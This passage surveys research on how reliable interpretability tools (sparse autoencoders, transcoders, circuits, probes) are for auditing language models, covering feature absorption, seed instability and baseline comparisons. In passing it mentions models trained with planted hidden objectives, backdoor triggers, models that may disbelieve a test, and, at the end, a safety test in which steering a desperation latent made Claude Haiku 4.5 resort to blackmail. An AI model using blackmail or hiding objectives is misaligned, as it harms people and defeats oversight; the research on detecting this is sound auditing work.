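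Other evidence also indicates that trained SAEs differ from random alternatives. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active latents on a prompt, removed different combinations of them, and measured how well the separate effects added up to the joint effect on the model's answer. They repeated this with random rotations of the same 16 directions. In a grammar test on Mistral 7B, adding the separate effects left about 2% of the variation in the joint effect unexplained for the SAE's directions and 12% for the rotated ones. The SAE's directions did better in all 18 combinations of model and task, so they are more useful than arbitrary directions for predicting the effects of an intervention. They could still differ from the model's own features.

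### Interpretable latents in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same average and spread. They then trained SAEs on the resulting activations and had a language model label 100 latents from each. In the largest model, the labels predicted the latents' activity about as well for the random networks as for the trained one, though the gap was wider in small models.

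A random network can produce such latents because the same word enters it as the same list of numbers each time. A latent can therefore respond to the word "nature" even if the network has learned nothing about nature. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a fresh set of random numbers every time it appeared, the labels did little better than chance. They also found that in the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random networks they mostly still responded to only one or a few.

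Several replies in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, attribute the result to the scoring method. Latents that respond to one word are the easiest to label, so a random network full of them gets a high average score. The thread also cites a 2023 test in which Bricken and colleagues tried an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-word latents but could make little sense of the rest.

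These replies are convincing about the average score, and Heap and colleagues largely agree with them. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. Another reply in the thread raises a more serious problem for auditors, that SAEs may learn the features of the data instead of those of the model. A latent that is active on text about fraud might then reflect only the words in the text and not how the model uses the topic.

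### Feature absorption

An SAE can also find a real feature but miss particular cases of it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the first letters of words, because anyone can check the right answer. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model can spell "short".

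On that word, a different latent, number 1085, was active. It responds to variants of "short", and its direction contains a small "starts with S" component, about a fifth as large as the one in latent 6510. But latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Removing it greatly weakened the model's preference for the letter S, but had little effect when Chanin and colleagues first took out its "starts with S" component. They call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

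The SAE's training loss rewards absorption. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for the word "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Ignoring everything else about the words, "snake" has the activation p and "short" has p + c. An SAE can represent "short" in two ways:

- With separate latents for p and c, both are active at strength 1, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ.
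- With a merged latent in the direction (p + c)/√2, only that latent is active, at strength √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ.

Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the merged latent gives the lower loss for any λ above zero. The general latent must then be inactive on "short". Its encoder can do this by computing ReLU(p·x − c·x), which is 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short".

Chanin and colleagues produced the same effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only with a more common one, the SAE merged them. The researchers then examined hundreds of SAEs for real language models and found absorption in every one, more often in those with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latent does not activate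 at all and a single other latent clearly replaces it.

An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that a property is absent. Suppose a latent that is active on most examples of deception stays inactive while the model prepares a company's accounts. The model may be honest, or a latent for "false invoices" may have absorbed the deception feature. Checking another 300 invoices would not help, because the latent would miss any false ones for the same reason. The latent's label would not show the problem either, because the labelling model is shown only texts that activate the latent, not the ones it misses. The auditor would need known examples of deception about invoices to discover that the latent misses them.

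### Latents that depend on the wording

Rewording a text is another partial check, because a latent that tracks meaning should stay active when only the wording changes. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. As the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and the number active at once rose from 32 to 128, the share of rare latents that stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 65% to 58.5%. Common latents stayed active at least 95% of the time.

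Varying the two settings separately showed that the number of active latents was the main cause. Raising it from 32 to 128 lowered the survival rate of rare latents by 14.8 percentage points on average, while dictionary size made a difference of about 2 points. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so an analyst who tuned the SAE for variance explained would have made its rare latents less reliable.

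The problem arises at the cutoff. If the SAE keeps 128 latents, the one ranked 128th is active and the one ranked 129th is not, even if their scores are almost equal. In one example, a latent dropped from rank 128 to rank 155 when the sentence was paraphrased. Of the latents closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out after rewording, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it.

Huang and colleagues added a training penalty to keep latents above the cutoff when the wording changes. On new texts, this raised the survival rate of rare latents from 46.7% to 55.5%, so almost half still dropped out. The penalty helped slightly on a Qwen model and not at all on Gemma 2 9B. Some latents may drop out correctly, because they track a particular word that the paraphrase removed. The researchers trained the SAEs on single tokens but tested them on the average activation across a short text, so the rates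 could differ for an auditor who reads one token at a time.

### Transcoders that take a different route

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can reach the right output by the wrong method, using a tiny model that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It handles each number separately with two neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

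A transcoder trained on this model normally finds the same method. Olah then made one input, a list of three 1s followed by zeros, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder formed a latent specific to this list that produced the whole answer, because one active latent is sparser than three. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the model had memorised the list. Olah mostly fixed the problem by also training the transcoder to match how the model's output changes when the input changes slightly, but he describes the work as very preliminary.

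Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, can also leave out steps that a model computes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a hand-built two-layer network with four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer computes whether exactly one of a and b is true and whether exactly one of c and d is true, and the second layer checks that both conditions hold. The transcoder reproduced the network perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any latents in the second layer. Instead, eight latents in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

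The sparsity penalty encourages this because it depends on the combined length of everything a latent writes. The penalty for a latent that writes equally to four layers is only twice the penalty for one that writes to a single layer (√4 = 2), while the penalty for four separate latents is four times as large.

A longer post on the same work describes similar signs in real models. The researchers studied how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" in the text of a common software licence. Ordinary transcoders, which write only to their own layer, showed general latents for present-tense verbs contributing to the answer. The cross-layer version suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. Steering the verb latents changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented licence, which favours the ordinary transcoders' account. But nobody knows the true mechanism, and the researchers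 accept that the cross-layer version could be right in this case. A commenter objected that skipping a step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, which the toy experiment did not test.

This bias tends to make a cross-layer transcoder omit intermediate steps rather than add false ones, so it does not undermine the "Texas" step in the Dallas graph. The direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more doubtful, because the transcoder could have produced part of it.

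Even a circuit's faithfulness score can be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits found by automated methods on tasks for which researchers have a reference circuit. Sometimes the worse of two circuits of the same size had the higher score. In one group of such cases, choosing the circuit with the higher score lowered performance on new examples by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

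### How far toy results carry over

Artificial data may not resemble the activations of a real model. In Korznikov and colleagues' main data set, features occur independently, whereas features such as "Paris" and "France" often occur together in real data. They argue that realistic data would only make the task harder, but this is uncertain. Nobody knows how many features a real model stores, and the 32 per dimension in this data set may be too many.

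Their results show that success on artificial data may not carry over to real activations. TopK recovered far more planted features than the other types, yet on real activations its frozen versions again scored close to the fully trained one. Absorption did carry over, since Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern with four artificial features and in real SAEs. It is less clear whether the skipped steps will carry over. A lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs but may be impossible for the enormous number a language model can receive, which could force a transcoder to keep more intermediate steps.

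An auditor can use the toy cases as a list of errors to look for, but has to measure how often those errors occur in the model under audit. Researchers can get closer to real conditions by training a language model to have a known fault, although they still won't know its other features.

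## Repeated analyses: how results change with seeds, settings and data

When there is no known answer to check against, an auditor can still repeat an analysis to see whether the result holds. Two competent auditors who examine the same model should reach the same finding. If they disagree, at least one of their reports is wrong or incomplete, and a regulator would have good reason to reject a certificate that depended on which auditor did the work. Agreement does not prove that a finding is right, because both analyses may share a flaw such as feature absorption.

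### Random seeds

An SAE starts training from random weights, and a number called the seed determines them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. Latents have no natural order, so they used an algorithm to match latents one-to-one between two SAEs and maximize the pairs' average similarity. They did this once with the encoders' weights and once with the decoders'. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

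By this rule, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents for one layer of Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. Two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, shared 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the unmatched share slowly, and with nine for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each one still matched nothing in the other eight. Some unmatched latents had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

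Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other runs contained a similar one. The results depended on the type of SAE:

| SAE type (average number of active latents) | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of other runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
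|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (62) | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (58) | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK (64) | 89% | 52% | 10% |

These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule compared only decoder directions. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents still almost never recurred.

The latents that did not recur also mattered less on average. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to account for their being active less often. Many of the latents that did not recur responded to word fragments or punctuation. These results are reassuring for ordinary text but less so for an audit, because a backdoor's trigger could be this kind of rare string.

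Two runs can also capture the same information but divide it differently among their latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same part of the activation space. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features each had their own direction and another 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for the plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing. Many sets of directions can describe a plane equally well, and which set the SAE learns depends on the seed.

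Stability across repeated runs also distinguishes trained models from random ones, which label scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. An auditor can therefore use repeated runs to check a latent with a plausible label.

### How much consistency is possible

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should report consistency between runs as routinely as they report reconstruction error. If runs differ, the labels for one SAE's latents may be of little use for the next, and any circuit built from those latents is hard to replicate. They reached a consistency score of 0.80 with TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, after choosing the settings that gave the highest score.

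The score is the average similarity of the matched pairs, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the latents recurred. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1.0 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. The average also hides a difference between common and rare latents. Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.96 for the most frequently active latents and 0.51 for the rarest.

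The studies disagree about which type of sparse autoencoder (SAE) is more stable. Song and colleagues got their best scores from TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues used a different measure and tuned each type for consistency, which may explain some of the difference. An auditor cannot assume that the type with the best published score will be stable on another model.

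### Dictionary size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs converge on one list of features as they get larger. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. A latent that improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction carried information that SAE had missed, while one that worsened it duplicated information already there.

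An SAE with 1,536 latents contained both new latents and variants of those in an SAE with 768. One latent was for the phrase "make sure", and nothing in the smaller SAE resembled it. Other latents were narrower versions of ones in the smaller SAE, and some combined several of them. The sparsity penalty can lead to such combinations even when they add no information. For example, suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so two are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so only one is active and the penalty is lower.

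Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions.

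Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, although they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. The choice of size can therefore change an audit's findings. One auditor might find a latent for "concealing losses from investors", while another finds separate latents for concealment, losses and investors. The second auditor would have to notice that the three were active together to reach the same finding.

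### Which components belong to a circuit

The analyst's choices affect circuits even when the model and prompts stay the same. One well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". When the researchers who found it replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations from similar prompts, the circuit preserved 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". This percentage is called the circuit's faithfulness score.

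Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small, reasonable changes. The score fell when they used activations from a single other prompt instead of averages. In one version that replaced the connections between components instead of whole components, the median score was well over 100%. The score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model prefers the right name by 4 points on one prompt and 1 point on another, while the circuit prefers it by 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives a score of 100%, but calculating a score for each prompt (75% and 200%) and then averaging them gives 137.5%.

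These choices can also change which components belong to the circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that other researchers had built to compute what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only the position of each character. Setting it to zero removes that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Replacing it with its value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts. By this test, the connection isn't part of the circuit. Two auditors using different tests could disagree about the connection without either making a mistake, because they would be asking slightly different questions.

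Results also vary with the choice of example prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested automated methods that estimate how much each connection matters and keep the most important ones as a circuit. They made 100 new data sets by drawing examples at random from the original, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, averaged 0.56 across three simple tasks and three small models. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

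Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. On a task about choosing a later year, one setting gave a circuit of 10 connections for a small Llama model and another gave 28. The two circuits had only about three connections in common (an overlap of 0.086). They were almost equally accurate, each disagreeing with the full model on about a fifth of the examples, so an auditor could not have used accuracy to decide which to report.

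Some of this variation comes from the approximations, and better methods can reduce it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method that makes circuits much more stable when the examples change. It also attributes many extreme scores on single prompts, such as the 200% above, to how researchers define the score rather than to defects in the circuit.

But other variation seems to come from the model itself. The same paper finds that rewording a prompt tends to activate a different circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that circuits for variants of one task can overlap little, and that a circuit found on one variant can explain another poorly. It proposes grouping examples that the model seems to process in similar ways and finding a circuit for each group. If a model does use several mechanisms for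 one task, two auditors with different prompts may each reach conclusions that are right for their own prompts but don't generalise.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Better data and better estimates would not help if several explanations fit the same network equally well. This problem is called non-identifiability, and a logic gate is enough to show it. The XOR gate takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here is an invented network that computes it with two neurons, followed by another layer that turns their values into the output:

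| a | b | Neuron 1 (a + 2b) | Neuron 2 (2a + b) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

An analyst has to decide when a neuron counts as "on", and different thresholds can give different explanations that each fit all four rows of the truth table. If the threshold is 0.5 for neuron 1 and 2.5 for neuron 2, then neuron 1 computes "a or b", neuron 2 computes "a and b", and the output is 1 when the first is on and the second is off. Swapping the thresholds swaps the neurons' roles. With a threshold of 1.5 for both, neuron 1 copies b, neuron 2 copies a, and all the logic happens in the next layer.

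In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched a trained network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

Interventions can rule out some readings, including some of those in the invented example, but they left more than one explanation of the trained network. When the researchers started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out, they found 159 places that passed the intervention test perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks had more explanations. In the circuit-first search, the median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

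Language models may be less ambiguous because they have to do many things with the same neurons. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, although the decline levelled off after four. Nobody can count all the explanations in a large model, so it is unclear whether large models also have fewer. Until that is known, an auditor with one well-tested explanation should not assume it is the only one.

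### Choices in probes and natural language autoencoders

Probes are simpler, but the analyst still has to choose the layer, the token positions, the training examples and how to combine the token scores. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and a deception probe scores the ten that make up a lie at 0.9 and the rest at 0.1. The average score is 0.14 and the highest is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, an auditor who uses the average passes the answer, while one who uses the highest score flags it.

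Using the highest token score makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. If each token in an honest answer has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a 200-token answer has an 18% chance of at least one. For a 5,000-token transcript, the chance is over 99%.

A probe's results can also depend heavily on which tokens it reads, which examples it is trained on and how its scores are combined. A probe that reads the end of the question can detect only what the model represents before it answers, whereas one that reads the answer may respond to the words already written. Two auditors who train on different examples can end up with probes that detect different things. With 40 layers, three sets of positions and two ways of combining scores, an analyst has 240 versions to try. The best of 240 on a small test set will probably look better than it is, so the auditor should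 fix the choices in advance or test the best version on new examples.

Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) also involves choosing the text for its warm start. In August 2026, researchers trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and altered the summaries that Claude wrote for this first stage. In one version, every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 steps. In another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of the descriptions still mentioned the city. Reinforcement learning therefore tends to remove a slant that doesn't help reconstruct the activation.

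False content was much harder to remove. When the researchers told Claude to write false statements about the text, the finished NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal version. But a Claude model judged only 0.7% of the claims in the NLA's descriptions to be true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal version. Two auditors could use NLAs with nearly the same reconstruction score and get very different descriptions.

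This experiment used a small model and little training data, and even its normal NLA was much less accurate than Anthropic's. The false summaries also usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the reconstruction. The result still strengthens Šekrst and Geld's argument that a good reconstruction does not show that a description is true.

### Whether a useful explanation is enough

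Many of these researchers think different decompositions can each be useful. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE as a practical way of dividing up activations rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. Leask and colleagues advise trying several SAE sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. In their logic-gate study, Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it.

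This is a good reply when the auditor is looking for a fault. If one SAE out of five leads to a backdoor that the auditor can confirm, it doesn't matter that the other four didn't reveal it.

The reply is much weaker when the auditor finds nothing. Suppose the latent that would reveal a fault appears in a quarter of training runs. One SAE then has a 75% chance of missing it. The chance that every SAE misses it falls to 24% with five independent SAEs (0.75⁵) and about 6% with ten. Repeated runs are therefore worth doing, but the auditor doesn't know how often the latent would appear for a fault that nobody has found, and more seeds will not help if it never forms.

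To certify a mechanism, an auditor needs more than a useful explanation. Suppose two analyses attribute a model's refusals to different sets of components. Both explanations might predict refusals perfectly on the test prompts but imply different answers about whether the refusals would persist after further training that altered the first set. The auditor would have to find an experiment for which the two explanations make different predictions, or limit the certificate to the behaviour on which they agree. Song and colleagues similarly argue that unstable features can be acceptable in exploratory work, but safety verification needs a stated and tested level of stability.

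### Proposed remedies

One way to combine runs is to pool the latents from several SAEs, remove near-duplicates and build a new SAE from those that recur most often. Gerasimov and colleagues did this and found that, after brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had more stable latents. However, this method could discard a latent that reveals a rare fault but appears in only one run, so an auditor should keep the unusual latents as leads.

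Another approach is for auditors to share a dictionary. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained a single dictionary of 65,536 latents on four open models at once. To examine a new model, they ran all five on the same text and fitted one table of weights, D, that predicts the new model's activation h from the strengths z of the shared latents:

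h ≈ D·z

They then trained a second SAE on the remainder, h − D·z, which is the part the shared dictionary did not predict. Auditors can reuse the labels for the shared latents and concentrate on the remainder, where anything specific to the new model should appear.

Wu and Che tested this by training Mistral and Qwen models to promote a fictional dessert brand, an obsolete theory of planetary motion, or the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The top-ranked latent from the remainder matched the planted objective on both models with all three seeds. On Mistral, an ordinary SAE and a dictionary trained on a pair of models both failed to do this. Intervening on the remainder also stopped the planted behaviour without affecting responses to the control prompts.

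These results are encouraging, but the objectives were narrow and the researchers knew what they had planted. The shared dictionary also left 59% of the variance unexplained for Mistral and 73% for Qwen, so the remainder contains much more than faults. A fault that the reference models also have might not stand out. If every auditor uses the same dictionary, their agreement will come partly from the dictionary itself. Paulo and Belrose mention a similar problem with Google's first Gemma suite, in which every SAE started from the same seed, so similarities between them may be weak evidence about the model.

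Common reporting rules would at least make disagreements easier to trace. In their study of circuit variance, Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating each analysis on at least 100 resampled data sets and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, well above the 0.56 they measured. They also recommend disclosing when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. Their measure treats every connection as equally important, so a circuit could score below 0.8 even if its most important connections stay the same across repeats.

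Lan and colleagues want to turn such advice into guidelines that reviewers can apply. For circuits, they suggest trying several sets of prompts and recording how the results vary. For SAEs, they suggest checking how many known examples of a concept a latent misses. They also propose a public platform for replications, failed attempts and criticisms too short for a paper, and a system for tracing each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If a later study overturned one of those experiments, an auditor could see which claims depended on it.

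As precedents, they cite reporting standards for gene-expression experiments and a framework doctors use to grade medical evidence. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour and do not want anyone to rely on the system until researchers have tested and refined it in practice.

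## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

A reproducible finding can still be useless to an auditor, so researchers have tested SAEs on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests or changing what a model writes about. If an SAE finds the concepts a model uses, its latents should make these tasks easier. Researchers can score the results without a list of the model's true features, because the tasks have their own right and wrong answers. A fair test compares the SAE with the simplest method that does the same job, since an auditor would otherwise use that method.

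The easiest way to detect a concept is often to train a linear probe on the model's raw activations. An SAE takes far more data to train, and someone has to label its latents. Several of these studies report AUROC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a test of this kind in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful user requests, whether or not the model refused them. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on prompts unlike the training examples. They hoped that a probe limited to a few latents would rely on basic concepts such as danger or violence rather than the accidental patterns that a plain probe can pick up.

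The training set of 4,046 examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safeguards) to some harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. A second, "shifted" test set of 3,850 examples used prompts from other collections, new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

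Plain probes on Gemma 2 9B reached an AUROC of 1.0 on ordinary test prompts and about 0.999 on a test set with shifted data. The best single SAE latent did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents did well on ordinary test prompts but clearly worse on the shifted set, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap with plain probes.

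The team also trained plain probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on ordinary prompts but by 0.048 on the shifted set. The reconstructions therefore lacked information that the probes needed, and a test on ordinary prompts alone would barely have revealed the loss.

Because the plain probe was almost perfect, the test could show only whether the SAEs came close to matching it. They did not, possibly because they lacked latents for some relevant concepts or had learned them badly. "Harmful intent" also may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, since it depends partly on the values of the people who label the examples. Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes.

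The SAEs did help the researchers find faults in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless Alpaca prompts included questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison. The plain probes also benefited from this cleaning, so their high scores partly reflect work done with an SAE.

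The team then gave basic research on SAEs lower priority, as part of a wider change of strategy. The probing result alone would not have persuaded them, but they also cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge, and they worried that clear successes were so rare. They still expected SAEs to help investigate puzzling behaviour, but thought the field had invested too much in them.

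### A wider test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with five methods that used the raw activations. They used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each dataset, they trained the SAE probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers. The other five methods ranged from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, to a small neural network.

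They tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had the other methods. For each dataset, they selected the method with the best score on validation data (examples set aside for choosing between methods) and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. Adding an option can lower the test score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both sets of examples, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and 0.88 on the test data. The analyst would select the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test data than with logistic regression.

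With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected SAE probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried four harder conditions:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** between 5% and 95% of examples with the answer "yes".
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels reversed.
- **Shifted data:** eight datasets with altered test examples, such as translations into another language.

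SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings. For label noise and shifted data, validation scores would have been misleading, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In one failure on shifted data, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when they were translated into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

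An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting dangerous biology questions. That study used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token. When they tried its approach on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. When they also gave the plain probes a good way to combine information across tokens, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, which means that much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

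The SAEs again helped to expose bad data. One latent for ungrammatical text often did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and a panel of three language models classified about a quarter of a sample of the labels as wrong. Logistic regression could also pick out mislabelled sentences, but on those sentences the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. This is a real advantage, although it comes from one dataset and the "correct" answers came from other models.

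Artificial data help rule out badly defined concepts as the reason SAEs do worse than probes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports F1 scores, which are high only if a detector catches most positive cases and raises few false alarms. Plain probes for the 4,096 most common planted features averaged 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Because the features had exact definitions, the gap reflects a weakness in the SAEs.

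### Detection and steering in AxBench

Auditors may also want to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it less suspicious of a test. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The 144 training examples for each concept combined texts that expressed it, written by a language model, with ordinary responses.

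One of their simplest methods is difference in means, which subtracts one average from another:

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

To detect the concept in an activation x, the analyst calculates w·x. To steer, the analyst adds a multiple of w to x.

A language model marked each steered answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks:

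Score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but if any mark is zero, the whole score is zero. A method therefore gains nothing by filling an answer with mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge if the answer no longer makes sense.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
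| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the published labels of SAE latents, which might have given the SAEs an advantage. But the latent labelled with a concept was often a poor detector of it. Using labelled examples to choose the latent greatly improved detection, which suggests that the published labels were a large part of the problem. It did not improve steering. Counting words detected concepts almost as well as the better-chosen latents, so many of the concepts must have been easy to recognise from vocabulary alone.

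Prompting has an advantage at steering because developers train models to follow instructions. But it cannot replace activation steering in every part of an audit. It does not test whether a particular component causes a behaviour, and a model that suspects it is being tested may not believe a statement in the prompt that it isn't. For these purposes, comparing an SAE latent with difference in means is more relevant, and difference in means scored higher.

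### Better labels and newer SAEs

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because of poor labels. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags, such as "baseball", that people put on posts in Stack Exchange forums. After removing latents with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches in each forum and chose a separate steering strength for each match. On several forums, the steering scores came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but remained below those for prompting.

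This shows that some latents steer much better than the AxBench average. It is weaker evidence that SAEs can match fine-tuning, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's original list of concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts for which the SAE had a good latent, but an auditor has to use the concept the audit requires. Prompting also scored higher on their simpler concepts.

Even an accurate label may not show what a latent does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two latents that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent mattered for the numerical codes that represent colours in software. Looking at which later latents each one influences helped the researchers tell the two apart. In a safety test, they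 used the same approach on several latents for desperation, and only one of them made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail when they strengthened it.

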